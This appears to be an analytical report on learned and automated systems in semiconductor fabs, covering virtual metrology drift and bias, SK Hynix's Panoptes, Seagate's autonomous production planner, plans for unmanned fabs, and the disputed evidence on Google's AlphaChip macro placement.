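The prediction equals a + bu + 2, so the controller's offset estimate settles at a + 2. The controller therefore sets u = (100 − a − 2)/b, which makes the true result, a + bu, equal to 98 while an engineer's screen shows a steady 100. This error does not depend on the weight λ, so tuning the controller only changes how quickly it reaches the wrong thickness.

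The fab can find the bias by physically measuring some wafers and comparing the results with the predictions. If the differences vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 nm, the average of n differences has a standard error of 1/√n nm. For a bias of d nm to equal three standard errors, the fab needs n = 9/d² measurements.

| Bias | Measurements needed | Wafers processed, if the fab measures one in 25 |
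|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 3 | 75 |
| 1 nm | 9 | 225 |
| 0.5 nm | 36 | 900 |
| 0.25 nm | 144 | 3,600 |

The fab therefore detects the 2 nm bias within about three lots, but a 0.5 nm bias takes 36 lots, and even then the observed average has only about an even chance of passing the threshold. These numbers are optimistic in other ways too. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 nm, the fab needs four times as many measurements. It also needs about four times as many if the bias affects only one of four chambers and the fab samples them equally.

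A bias of 0.5 nm may not matter on a 100 nm film, but it can matter for much smaller features. Fabs adopt virtual metrology partly to take fewer measurements. A fab that goes from measuring one wafer in 25 to one in 100 would need 3,600 wafers to find the 0.5 nm bias. The same arithmetic applies to any audit sampling, and the fab can improve on it by choosing its samples well. For example, Onto Innovation's controller triggers measurements when a combination of product and machine is new or has gone unmeasured for too long.

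### Drift in real etching data

Bias of this sort is common because machines change after engineers have trained the model. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how badly such changes affect predictions. Five of the eight authors work at Samsung. They used two sets of etching records, one with 899 wafers and the other with 5,798, to predict a critical dimension, the size of a small feature on the wafer.

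They sorted the wafers by date, trained the models on the first quarter and kept the last 60% for a final test. They scored the predictions with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors)/(sum of squared deviations from the average)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always predicts the average of the test wafers scores 0, and a model that does worse than that scores below 0.

Choi and colleagues tested four kinds of fixed model, from linear regression to a transformer, on both sets. Seven of the eight final scores were negative. On the smaller set, linear regression scored 0.13 on the wafers just after the training and tuning period but −0.60 on the last 60%. A fab that tested this model for a short time and then left it alone would have greatly overestimated how well it would perform later.

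Models that kept updating did better. The study's own system, which adds two small corrections to a fixed linear model, scored 0.96 on the smaller set and 0.21 on the larger one. By far the more important correction is a moving average of recent prediction errors for each machine and chamber, similar to the one the standard controller uses for its offset. Without it, the scores fell to −0.44 and −0.59. Most of the benefit therefore came from tracking a bias, which fabs have long known how to do. On the larger set, even the best system explained only about a fifth of the variation, which limits its use for process control.

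The test also gave the updating models more feedback than they would get in a working fab. After each prediction, they received the wafer's true value and could be updated before the next one. Choi and colleagues note that fabs normally measure only a sample of wafers. The final test on the smaller set covered about 539 wafers, so a fab measuring one in 25 would have had only about 22 chances to correct the model. The experiment is good evidence that fixed models go wrong, but it probably overstates how well updating would work in a fab that measures few wafers.

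### Panoptes at SK Hynix

SK Hynix has the best-documented case of virtual metrology in mass production. Gauss Labs, which SK Hynix helped fund, launched its Panoptes software in November 2022, and SK Hynix began using it for thin-film deposition the following month. According to Moon's *SK Starts Wafer Process AI 'PanoptesVM' Operation*, the software uses readings such as pressure, temperature, gas flow and electrical current to predict the film's thickness and its refractive index, which is how strongly the film bends light. Because every wafer gets a prediction, SK Hynix can adjust the process wafer by wafer.

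Semiconductor Digest reported that process variability fell by an average of 21.5% after SK Hynix connected the predictions to process control. SK Hynix announced this figure in January 2023, about a month after the software went into production. According to Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs*, the reduction had risen to about 29% by February 2024, and Panoptes had made predictions for over 50 million wafers. A wafer receives many films during manufacturing, so the count probably includes the same wafers more than once.

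SK Hynix now uses the software for more than predicting film thickness. In February 2026, the company said that it was still using Panoptes in its production lines and had found differences between supposedly identical machines that sparse physical measurements had missed. Since 2025 it has also used GRACE with virtual metrology for overlay, the alignment of one printed layer with the layer below. GRACE calculates how strongly each input influenced a prediction, which helps engineers trace a problem to its cause. It is less clear whether the software covers etching. Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI-based Virtual Metrology solution, Panoptes VM 2.0* described plans in 2024 to cover it with models that also use data from earlier steps, but SK Hynix's 2026 announcement does not mention etching or give newer figures for wafers or variability.

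The 29% is difficult to interpret because it could refer to the standard deviation or to the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. If it refers to the variance, the standard deviation fell by only about 16%. SK Hynix has also not explained whether it calculated the figure from physical measurements or from predictions. This matters because a controller that follows the predictions will pull them towards the target even if the real films vary as much as before. The company must already have physical measurements from sampled wafers, and comparing their spread before and after would show whether the films became more uniform. It says that yield also improved, but not by how much.

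SK Hynix has used the software for more than three years and added new applications in that time, which suggests that it finds the software worthwhile. This is better evidence than the percentage, which comes from SK Hynix and a supplier it has invested in.

Gauss Labs also uses machine learning to remove noise from electron-microscope images of wafers. Asia Economy reports that this cuts imaging time to about a quarter, and that the company expects it to make the measuring machines 42% more productive. Such a model could also remove a real irregularity, so a fab would need to compare some cleaned images with slower, high-quality ones.

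### Estimates and smaller trials

The much larger figure from Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, came from a test on past deposition data, not from production. *Machine Learning based CVD Virtual Metrology in Mass Produced Semiconductor Process* (Xie and Stearrett, 2021) compared six prediction methods and five ways of filling in missing values. The data had 715 inputs, about 500 of which lacked around half their values. The two nonlinear methods did best. One of them, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, scored above 0.95 on its training data but only about 0.7 on test data.

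Xie and Stearrett take that 0.7 to mean that a fab could cut process variation by 70%. They did not run a controller, so this is an estimate, and an optimistic one. If a controller removed everything the model could predict, the variance would fall by 70% but the standard deviation by only about 45%. No feedback controller could do even that, because the prediction arrives after the machine has deposited the film. It can only correct the next wafer, and only for disturbances that last. Xie and Stearrett also do not say whether their test wafers came later than their training wafers. If the two were mixed, the test would have missed most of the drift that ruined the fixed models in Choi and colleagues' experiment.

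Ortega and colleagues, who worked for the software company Tignis, tested controllers on real deposition machines. These controllers learn the process model itself and retrain when performance falls. The team reports that thickness errors fell by over 25%. Its charts compare a batch before retraining with a batch after it. In one case, the first batch followed an abrupt change to the machine, when errors were bound to be large. The improvement would probably be smaller if measured against a conventional controller that an engineer had just adjusted.

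Fabs can also gain by making better use of their existing measurements. *A hybrid non-threaded run-to-run control and incorporation of multiphysics models* (Wang, 2016) describes a controller at a high-volume flash memory fab. It combined measurements across production contexts, replacing a controller that kept a separate history for each. Process capability, which compares the permitted range with the actual spread, rose by 8% at one of the most critical steps. The gain is modest compared with the figures for Panoptes, but Wang names both the measure and the control method that was replaced.

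### TSMC and Nvidia

TSMC publishes less about the effects of its learned systems than SK Hynix does. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says it uses machine learning, neural networks and computer vision in yield analysis, process control, equipment failure detection, virtual metrology and defect inspection. It has also put AI into its dispatching system and is introducing generative AI to help engineers find and analyse process variation. The company gives no measured gain for any of these and does not say which decisions the software makes without approval.

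According to the report, TSMC had no customer-initiated safety recalls in 2025, and an outside auditor checked its quality management against standards that include one for the car industry. These results are reassuring about overall quality, but they can't show whether a particular model helped.

In June 2026, Nvidia announced that TSMC was using Nvidia's processors and software in several parts of its business, and gave some figures (Nvidia, 2026).

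| Area | Use at TSMC | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Calculating mask patterns | 20% to 50% better cost-effectiveness or cycle time than with ordinary processors |
| Materials | Simulating chemistry | 50 times faster on average |
| Process control | Reducing hundreds of thousands of process parameters to inputs for learned models | A "significant reduction in process variation", without a figure |
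| Inspection | Classifying defects in images | Better detection and less relabelling, without figures |
| Scheduling | Calculating schedules under complex constraints | "Notable improvements in fab productivity", without a figure |
| Fab layout | Building a virtual fab to try out arrangements of machines | TSMC is still exploring this |

Both numerical gains are in computing. A chemistry simulation that runs 50 times faster may shorten the search for a new material, but it does not make a fab 50 times more productive. Nvidia does not specify how much of the lithography gain was in cost and how much in time. The cycle time is presumably for the mask calculation, not for a wafer passing through the fab. Nvidia makes only general claims about process control, inspection and scheduling, where better software might directly affect output or yield.

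TSMC uses Nvidia processors to calculate mask patterns and production schedules for the fabs that will make the next Nvidia processors. At present, the processors mainly speed up calculation. The lithography and chemistry programs solve physical equations, and the scheduling program searches for a plan that meets TSMC's constraints. The learned models in process control and inspection could more easily go wrong in ways that are hard to see, and Nvidia and TSMC have published the least about them.

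### Who may change a recipe

A recipe is the list of settings a machine follows for a given step. A run-to-run controller normally keeps the recipe and adjusts a few of its values. Ortega and colleagues write that conventional controllers usually take no more than three inputs, while learned ones can take any number. Their system calculates offsets from a base recipe, so engineers still decide what the process is meant to do.

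People can't approve each adjustment at SK Hynix, where the software made over 50 million predictions in about 14 months, or more than one a second. They have to approve the model and the controller instead. Panoptes 2.0 automatically selects the best-performing model for the data. Ortega and colleagues say that model updates can be fully automatic and that a process engineer can deploy the controller without help from data scientists. Neither company's public account explains who approves a new version before it affects wafers.

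Automatic retraining is especially risky in a controlled process. If a controller works well and lengthens the deposition whenever the machine slows down, the records will show many different deposition times, all with a thickness near 100 nm. A model trained on these records alone could give an estimate near zero for b, the effect of deposition time on thickness. Because the controller divides by b, it would then respond to a small error with an enormous change in the setting. Ortega and colleagues found that a fab's existing data was never enough to build their controllers, though for the simpler reason that production recipes hardly vary. They had to run extra experiments with deliberately different settings every time. A fab should therefore let software update the offset a but require an engineer's approval, and preferably new experiments, before changing b.

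Caps on the settings are sensible and would stop that kind of runaway correction, but they do little against a slow bias. In the deposition example, the 2 nm bias shortened a 50-second step by one second, which a cap of 5% in either direction would have allowed. Ortega and colleagues say their models update "with guardrails" but do not describe the guardrails.

In one design that Ai and colleagues studied, the controller keeps its last estimate when measurements stop arriving, until a newer one comes in. This is safe only for a short time because the machine continues to drift. Ortega and colleagues instead retrain their controllers when performance drops below a threshold. These controllers use recent physical measurements, so a bias can trigger the retraining. A controller that measured its performance by virtual metrology alone would report no problem despite the bias.

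SK Hynix wants to go much further. In a joint announcement with SK Hynix a week after the one about TSMC, Nvidia (2026) described the aim as "fully autonomous fab operations". The two companies are exploring how AI agents could reason over fab data and automate tasks. An agent allowed to adjust one machine's offset could do only limited damage before a physical measurement exposed the error, but it would be much harder to check if it could also reduce the number of physical measurements. People who are not responsible for the agent's results should therefore control the sampling rate.

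## What companies disclose about planning and logistics

Planning software works out how many wafers to start, which lots to hurry and when to promise delivery. It does not process the wafers itself, so its mistakes usually lead to late orders or unsold stock. Seagate's fab in Northern Ireland is the clearest public case of a factory handing such decisions to software, though that software does not learn from data. Public accounts of Seagate's planning above the fab level are much vaguer about the method and who approves the result.

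### From an order to a delivered chip

A chipmaker has to forecast demand because customers want chips sooner than a fab can make them. It also has to forecast yield. Suppose a customer needs 12,000 chips, each wafer holds 60, and the chipmaker expects 70% of the chips to work. Each wafer should give 42 good chips, so the fab starts 286 wafers, or about 12 lots. If the yield turns out to be 60%, the customer will be about 1,700 chips short, and replacement wafers would take months.

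When orders exceed capacity, the company has to decide whose orders to cut. Sharing capacity in proportion to orders rewards exaggeration, even though it seems fair. Suppose two customers each need 600 wafers and the fab can make 900. If both order honestly, each gets 450. If one orders 1,200 instead, it gets 600 and the other gets 300. A forecasting model trained only on these orders will predict demand that never existed, whereas a salesperson who knows the customer might spot the exaggeration.

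The company buys silicon, gases, chemicals and spare parts using the same forecasts, so a forecasting error can affect these purchases too. In a modern fab, automated vehicles carry most wafer lots between machines. Before shipping finished chips, the company must check that export rules allow the sale, but a customer can defeat that check by hiding its identity.

### Seagate's production planner

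Seagate's fab makes about a quarter of the world's read-write heads for hard drives. Robert Wallace of Seagate and Jamie Potter, chief executive of Flexciton, described Seagate's new planner in slides from November 2025, *Autonomous production planning with Flex Planner & Spotlight*. They say staff previously decided wafer starts in Excel and adjusted lots' priorities according to how late they were. Managers decided when to service machines, and technicians on the factory floor still chose some of the work by hand. Steele and colleagues point out that prioritizing one lot delays others, and that if every lot is marked urgent, none gets priority.

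The new planner looks two to four weeks ahead. For each period of a few hours, it calculates how many lots of each product each group of machines should process at each step. It uses linear programming, a form of mathematical optimisation without the yes-or-no choices of mixed-integer programming. A linear plan can call for 7.5 lots, which no machine can process, but a solver can find it much faster than a mixed-integer plan. Separate software then schedules the individual machines, and its calculation penalises schedules that fall short of the planner's targets.

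A small example shows how this works. Suppose a group of machines has 40 hours available. A lot of product A takes two hours and a lot of product B takes one. There are 15 lots of A and 30 of B waiting, and managers value a finished lot of A at 3 points and one of B at 1 point. If a and b are the numbers of lots to process, the planner maximises

3a + b

subject to 2a + b ≤ 40, a ≤ 15 and b ≤ 30. The best plan is 15 lots of A and 10 of B. One more machine-hour would allow one more lot of B, so an extra hour is worth one point. This value is called the shadow price. Postponing four hours of maintenance would therefore gain four points.

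Steele and colleagues explain that their model can identify what limits the fab and rank possible remedies by how much they would help. A companion tool called Spotlight recommends, for example, which maintenance jobs to move. The four points in the example cover only the extra production. Unless somebody also estimates the cost of running a machine that is due for service, the ranking will favour delaying maintenance. Steele and colleagues say the suggestions go to daily production meetings, and Seagate sensibly leaves people to judge them.

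Managers also keep control of the objectives. If they cut the value of A in the example from 3 points to 1.5, the best plan changes to 5 lots of A and 30 of B. Someone who sets these values can redirect most of the fab's work without approving any targets.

### How much Seagate delegated

Seagate began using the planner in October 2024, first at what Wallace and Potter call "50% dial-in" and then at 100%. They do not define the 50%, which may mean that the fab gave equal weight to the planner's priorities and the old ones. They report that the planner has made all planning decisions since the end of November 2024.

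"All" seems too strong, because the planner only recommends changes to maintenance. It is also unclear whether wafer starts are automated. Wallace and Potter's diagram of the new process shows them as automated, but their summary lists wafer-starts planning among the improvements still to come. The planner clearly controls the production targets, which reach the factory floor as adjusted priorities for lots. The fab's dispatching system still sends the lots to the machines.

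The constraints in the equations limit the targets the planner can set, provided the model matches the fab. Wallace and Potter report that the modelled and actual numbers of lot moves differed by less than 10%. Steele and colleagues say the planner can change the targets without anyone intervening when the fab scraps many lots and takes machines offline. Neither account describes what Seagate would do if the planner failed, or who would notice first.

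### Conflicting results

Wallace and Potter give two different sets of figures for how well lots kept to the plan.

| Measure | Detailed results | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of lots around their planned progress (standard deviation) | 30% lower | 57% lower |
| Lots more than seven days behind | 10% fewer | 70% fewer |

If 100 lots were badly late before, 90 would still be badly late according to the detailed results, but only 30 according to the summary. The 10% in the detailed results might be a drop in percentage points. For example, a fall from 14% of lots to 4% is a drop of 10 points and a reduction of about 70%. That would not explain why the two figures for the spread differ, though these could come from different periods. Wallace and Potter don't explain either difference.

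Wallace and Potter also report that cycle time improved by at least 8%, while unfinished work in the fab rose by about 16% over five months. Over the long run, average cycle time equals the average amount of unfinished work divided by the rate of output. If unfinished work rose by 16% and cycle time actually fell by 8%, output would have to rise by about 26% (1.16/0.92 = 1.26). They report no such increase. They say the planner put cycle time on a lower trendline, so the 8% is probably a comparison with the cycle time they would have expected with that much work in the fab. If so, the accuracy of the 8% figure depends on how well the old trendline predicts what would have happened without the planner.

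All these before-and-after figures have the same weakness as those for Seagate's lithography scheduler, because the product mix or staffing may have changed too. Flexciton also kept improving the planner during the period. Comparing the 50% and 100% phases could have helped, since a real effect should have grown between them, but Wallace and Potter don't report them separately. The 50% phase also lasted two months at most, which is short for a fab where lots take weeks to finish.

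Seagate left the planner in charge for a year, which it would be unlikely to do if the planner had caused serious trouble, so the planner probably helps. The size of the benefit is unknown. The case shows more clearly that a company can delegate a large part of its planning to software.

### Planning above the fab

Seagate also uses software to plan its whole supply chain. Technology Record (2021), a trade magazine, describes a system from the software company Adexa that sets delivery dates for customers and production plans for the factories. The article credits the system with cutting planning time by up to 50% and says that Seagate generates plans "autonomously". It does not specify whether the software makes the final decision or calculates a plan that a manager then accepts.

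Eyelit's *Seagate Data Storage E2E Planning Solution*, a software vendor's case study, lists 575 sites, over 3,000 part numbers, more than 190,000 possible substitutions and millions of work orders a day. People cannot approve planning on this scale in detail and could at best approve totals and look into exceptions.

Neither account shows that the software uses machine learning. They also don't explain how Seagate divides scarce capacity among customers, who authorises purchases, or how it screens orders against export rules. The evidence is thin and comes entirely from material promoting a product.

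A more useful disclosure would compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as last quarter's sales, and report how often planners changed the software's plan and whether their changes helped. The rate of changes alone would be ambiguous, because a low rate, such as 2% of recommendations, could mean that the software is very good or that planners have stopped checking its output.

Errors at this level can affect daily work in the fab. If the company promises an impossible delivery date, a fab planner that uses the date as its target will speed up those lots at the expense of others, and the dispatching system will follow that plan. Steele and colleagues want to close the gap between delivery commitments and daily work in the fab because the two often conflict. But closing it might also remove a chance for a production manager to notice that a promised date is impossible.

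### Plans for unmanned fabs

Several memory makers want to automate much more than planning. Their announcements mix existing systems with goals for 2030.

| Company | In place by November 2026 | Planned or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Data sharing with over 60 suppliers; a robotics team | Robots in chip fabs from 2028; a reported aim of fully unmanned fabs by 2030 |
| SK Hynix | A completed trial of a virtual fab | An "autonomous fab" by 2030 |
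| Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron | Working-level talks on charging fab robots | A common charging standard, with no agreed date |

*삼성전자, 소부장 협력사와 데이터 공유 생태계 만든다* (박, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper ETNews, reports Samsung's 2030 aim, citing industry sources. Samsung's own announcement is broader and more cautious. Samsung (2026) plans to turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030, with AI agents for quality control, production and logistics, but does not mention chip fabs specifically or promise to remove all staff. The company also said it would present a governance strategy that builds in safety mechanisms from the design stage, but at an invitation-only event for customers and partners, which doesn't help outsiders judge those mechanisms.

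Samsung's data sharing is further along. ETNews reports that the company gives suppliers, mostly equipment makers, real-time access to some process data that it previously restricted for security reasons, so that they can analyse it jointly and use it in AI models that detect faults. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) adds that suppliers can diagnose some machine faults remotely instead of sending a technician. The motive in the title is Saleem's interpretation, and Samsung's announcement does not mention unions. Giving more suppliers access to the data may help catch more faults, but each new connection gives attackers another possible way in.

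Samsung's robots are at an earlier stage. A second ETNews article, 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, reports that the company planned to choose partners by the end of 2026, evaluate the technology in 2027 and bring robots into its fabs from 2028. That would leave about two years to reach the reported 2030 aim. People still maintain equipment, supply parts and look after the building. Samsung is expected to begin with preventive maintenance, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*. This seems a hard place to start because it involves taking apart many different machines.

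SK Hynix's head of digital transformation, Doh Seung-yong, explained the company's plan by saying that demand for AI chips was growing faster than the industry could build fabs, so existing fabs had to become more productive (The Korea Times, 2026). Cleanroom Technology's *SK Hynix to build AI‑driven autonomous fab by 2030* describes software for production, defect detection and maintenance scheduling, robots for the factory floor, and a virtual copy of the fab for testing changes. IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom applies digital twins to SK Hynix semiconductor fabs* reports that the virtual copy has passed a first trial run by SK Telecom, which plans to introduce it commercially in phases.

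*Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes talks about batteries, connectors and charging stations for fab robots, with no approved specification. The talks are more modest than some coverage suggests. *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026), for example, presents them as groundwork for unmanned manufacturing. A charging standard would let a fab buy robots from several makers, and would be most useful in some older fabs, where people still carry wafers by hand.

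### What technicians notice

Removing staff would also remove checks that aren't written into any procedure. A technician may hear a pump running roughly, see residue in a chamber or wonder why a batch of wafers has been sitting in a corner for two days. Suppose alarms catch 90 of every 100 faults and technicians notice 3 of the other 10. Without the technicians, the fab would miss 10 faults instead of 7, over 40% more.

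The technicians add this protection only if they look at something other than the software's output. An engineer cleaning a deposition chamber might notice signs of a problem that a biased thickness prediction has hidden for weeks from control-room engineers who see only the prediction. Maintenance is therefore probably one of the more valuable informal checks, and Samsung is expected to automate it first.

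There are also good arguments for using robots. People bring particles into the fab, skip steps when they are tired and occasionally tamper with equipment. A robot with cameras could photograph the same part at every service, which would leave a much better record than a technician's memory. But it would look only for what its designers thought to include, and somebody would still have to examine the pictures.

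Fabs could measure what they might lose when robots take over a job from technicians. For a year beforehand, the technicians could log every problem they notice before an alarm goes off. Engineers could then plant some of the same faults, such as a worn seal or a mislabelled part, on machines that are not processing customers' wafers, and count how many the robots find. Samsung's evaluation in 2027 would be a convenient time to try this.

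## The disputed evidence on chip layout by reinforcement learning

Outsiders have to take most figures about learned systems in chip factories on trust. They can check more about chip layout, because Google released code for its layout system, now called AlphaChip, and other researchers ran it on public designs. In those tests, older methods that need much less computation have mostly done better. Google still uses AlphaChip's layouts in its own AI chips and reports that they are better than its engineers' layouts. Nobody outside the company can repeat its original experiment, because it used secret circuits.

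### Placing the large blocks

A layout tool starts from a netlist, which lists a circuit's components and the connections between them. Millions of these components are standard cells, which are tiny logic gates, and a few hundred are macros, much larger ready-made blocks that usually hold memory. Software can place standard cells well by treating them as points, but macros are too big for that, and a badly placed one forces many wires to take detours. Engineers have traditionally spent weeks or months trying out macro positions.

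Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in the journal Nature, treat macro placement as a kind of board game. Their reinforcement-learning agent places macros one at a time on a grid, starting with the largest. A filter blocks positions where a macro would overlap another or make part of the grid too crowded. When all the macros are in place, a simple program that treats wires as springs positions clusters of standard cells. Only then does the agent receive its reward:

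reward = −wire length − λ × congestion − γ × density

All three terms are quick estimates. The wire length of a connection is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around its endpoints, so a connection between the points (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) counts as 3 + 4 = 7. Congestion is how full the wiring space is, averaged over the fullest 10% of grid cells. Density is how tightly the components are packed. The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density matter compared with wire length.

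The agent needs estimates because it learns from tens of thousands of layouts, and design software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one properly. At that speed, 10,000 evaluations in a row would take 82 years.

### Why a good score can mean a bad chip

The reward does not include timing, meaning whether every signal arrives before the next clock tick. Suppose a new layout shortens 999 wires by 10 micrometres each and lengthens one by 3,000. Total wire length falls by almost 7,000 micrometres, so the reward rises. But if the long wire is on the slowest path, the whole chip has to run more slowly.

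Averaging can also hide a local problem. A grid of 30 rows and 30 columns, about the average size in Google's experiments, has 900 cells, so the congestion term covers the 90 most congested. If 89 of them are 80% full and one needs 160% of the available space, the average is only 81%. The routing software would have to send many wires around that cell, making them longer and slower.

In Google's own results for one circuit, RePlAce, a free academic placement program, produced wires about 9% shorter than the agent's. However, the slowest signal in RePlAce's layout missed its deadline by 193 picoseconds, compared with 11 in the agent's, and Mirhoseini and colleagues considered RePlAce's layout unusable.

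### Google's 2021 experiment

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested the agent on five blocks of a TPU (tensor processing unit), Google's AI accelerator. They first pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 other TPU blocks, then trained it on each test block for up to six hours. They compared its layouts with RePlAce's and with those Google's engineers had made over several months for the previous TPU.

On all five blocks, the slowest signal in the agent's layout was closer to its deadline than the slowest in the engineers'. The agent's layouts also used less power on three blocks and had shorter wires on three, but they had a smaller total of timing misses on only two. These results roughly support the paper's claim that the layouts are "superior or comparable" to human ones, but only weakly support "superhuman", the word Google adopted later.

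The team also compared the agent with simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. Annealing starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that improve the layout and, early on, accepts some that make it worse to avoid getting stuck. In Google's test, annealing produced 14.4% longer wires and 24.1% more congestion than the agent, although it used more computing (2,880 processor-hours against 1,920, counting a graphics processor as ten ordinary ones).

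Those 1,920 hours exclude pre-training, which comes to about 19,200 hours on the same basis. Google can spread that over many future blocks, but dividing it among the five test blocks alone would triple the hours for each. The comparison also covered only the estimates, not the timing or power of a finished layout.

### Critics and replies

Google released its code in 2022 but supplied two important parts only as compiled programs and kept the TPU blocks secret. For *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts and tested the system on open designs. According to Markov's summary in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), both annealing and commercial software beat Google's system.

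Markov combined this study with an unpublished one by a second group at Google and concluded that the Nature paper's claims did not hold up. Some objections concern the baselines, such as Google's use of RePlAce on clusters of cells when its developers had designed it for millions of individual cells. Others concern the selection of evidence, since Google reported only five blocks out of many. *The False Dawn* (2023), an earlier version of Markov's critique, adds that no reinforcement-learning method reached the top five in an open research contest that year.

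Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that Markov had co-written the unpublished study without saying so and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They add that an internal Google committee had found the study's conclusions unsupported. The San Diego group has a stake too, because Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce. Markov also cites fraud allegations from a lawsuit by a researcher Google had dismissed. Goldie and colleagues deny any fraud and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the researcher admitted having no evidence of it.

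Nature attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 and began a second review. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the original team, who also released a trained version of AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues quote a Nature editor's finding that "there is little that actually needs correcting". Markov objects that the addendum's new results cover only one more TPU block, which is also secret. Nature let the paper stand, but a journal review does not repeat the experiment. A second Google team did replicate the results before the code's release, which makes a simple mistake less likely but does not test the choice of blocks and baselines.

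The most useful part of Goldie and colleagues' reply is a list of technical faults in the San Diego study, because the San Diego group could fix most of them. It did so in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025.

| Objection | 2023 study | Updated study |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | None | Google's trained version, plus the group's own pre-training |
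| Too little computing | 26 programs collecting experience and 8 graphics processors, against Google's 512 and 16 | 256 programs and 8 graphics processors |
| Training stopped too early | Google judged it unfinished in all four cases with published curves | Twice the number of training rounds that Google suggests |
| Outdated technology | 45 and 12 nanometres | 7-nanometre designs added |

### The updated test

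Cheng and colleagues used three open designs with 133 to 324 macros, each in three manufacturing technologies, and carried every layout through to finished wiring with commercial software. They also asked experts at IBM, ETH Zurich and their own university to place the macros by hand.

Across the nine cases, annealing had the best estimated score in six and AlphaChip in the other three. Software from Cadence, a large supplier of design tools, produced the shortest finished wires in eight. AlphaChip's timing was better than annealing's in most cases. On the two larger designs, however, the human experts beat Google's trained version in five of six cases, and they took less than 12 hours per design.

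The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in the 45-nanometre technology show how far the estimates can mislead:

| Method | Estimated cost (lower is better) | Finished wire length | Slowest signal late by | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 230 ps | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 230 ps | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | 191 ps | 0.3 |
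| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 144 ps | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 97 ps | – |

The human layout had the worst estimated cost and the best timing. An agent trained on that estimate would have learned to avoid it.

Cheng and colleagues measured this problem on 30 AlphaChip layouts of another processor, Ariane. Their rank correlations imply that, for any two of these layouts, the one with the better estimate also had the shorter finished wires about 70% of the time. It had the better worst-case timing only about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

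Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar analysis in the 2023 study because it left out layouts with poor scores. This is fair, because an estimate can be useful for rejecting terrible layouts even if it can't rank decent ones. But an engineer who already has several decent layouts needs to choose between them, and the estimate is almost no help in comparing their timing. Google also defends the estimate by arguing that language models learn from a noisy target too, the next word. This explains why a weak estimate can still be useful for training, but it doesn't make the estimate a good test of the result.

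The updated study did support Google on one point. The 2023 study had found that AlphaChip benefited from layout information supplied by commercial software. Goldie and colleagues called the experiment behind that finding contrived, and the benefit disappeared when Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer code on a 7-nanometre design.

### What outsiders still cannot test

Cheng and colleagues probably ran the software correctly, because on the one 7-nanometre circuit that Google has made public, they got an estimated cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's own published run. Annealing did better still, at 0.750. On a version of the circuit four times as large, with 532 macros, annealing took 10 hours, compared with 189 for AlphaChip, and produced wires that were 12% shorter. Google's files for this circuit lack timing information, so nobody outside the company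 can complete the layout and compare the timing.

Pre-training is harder to judge. Google reported that an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained agent produced in six. Cheng and colleagues found no such speed-up on Ariane, though training on the 532-macro circuit succeeded only with pre-training. Pre-training on variants of one large design did not converge when they used five or more variants.

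The San Diego group did not have Google's collection of earlier blocks from the same family of chips. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Google recommends that users pre-train on their own blocks instead of relying on the version Google trained. A company with twenty good blocks of its own might therefore get better results than the San Diego group. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the Nature results by outsiders.

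The best evidence in Google's favour is a blind test from May 2020, which Goldie and colleagues describe. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the responsible engineer ranked finished layouts without knowing which method had made them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Finished layouts are the right measure, but Google did not publish the data, and it could not name the commercial placers because software licences usually forbid public comparisons.

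These results may not contradict the San Diego ones. AlphaChip could be better than commercial software on TPU blocks, for which it has had relevant training, and worse elsewhere. Google could settle much of the dispute by releasing one disguised TPU block with complete timing data. The magazine Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results and did not get them.

### Use in Google's processors

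Google has used AlphaChip to lay out more blocks in each new TPU. Goldie and colleagues count 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. They also count seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

Google's use of AlphaChip layouts in its TPUs is good evidence that the layouts are usable, because Google spends billions on TPUs, and Goldie and colleagues recall that it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust. It doesn't show that AlphaChip was the best choice, because Google did not also build the same chips with layouts from annealing or commercial tools. Google reports that AlphaChip's layouts for these chips had shorter wires than its engineers achieved. This is weak evidence that AlphaChip was the best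 choice, because RePlAce also had shorter wires than the engineers on four of the five blocks in the Nature paper, and Google rejected three of its layouts.

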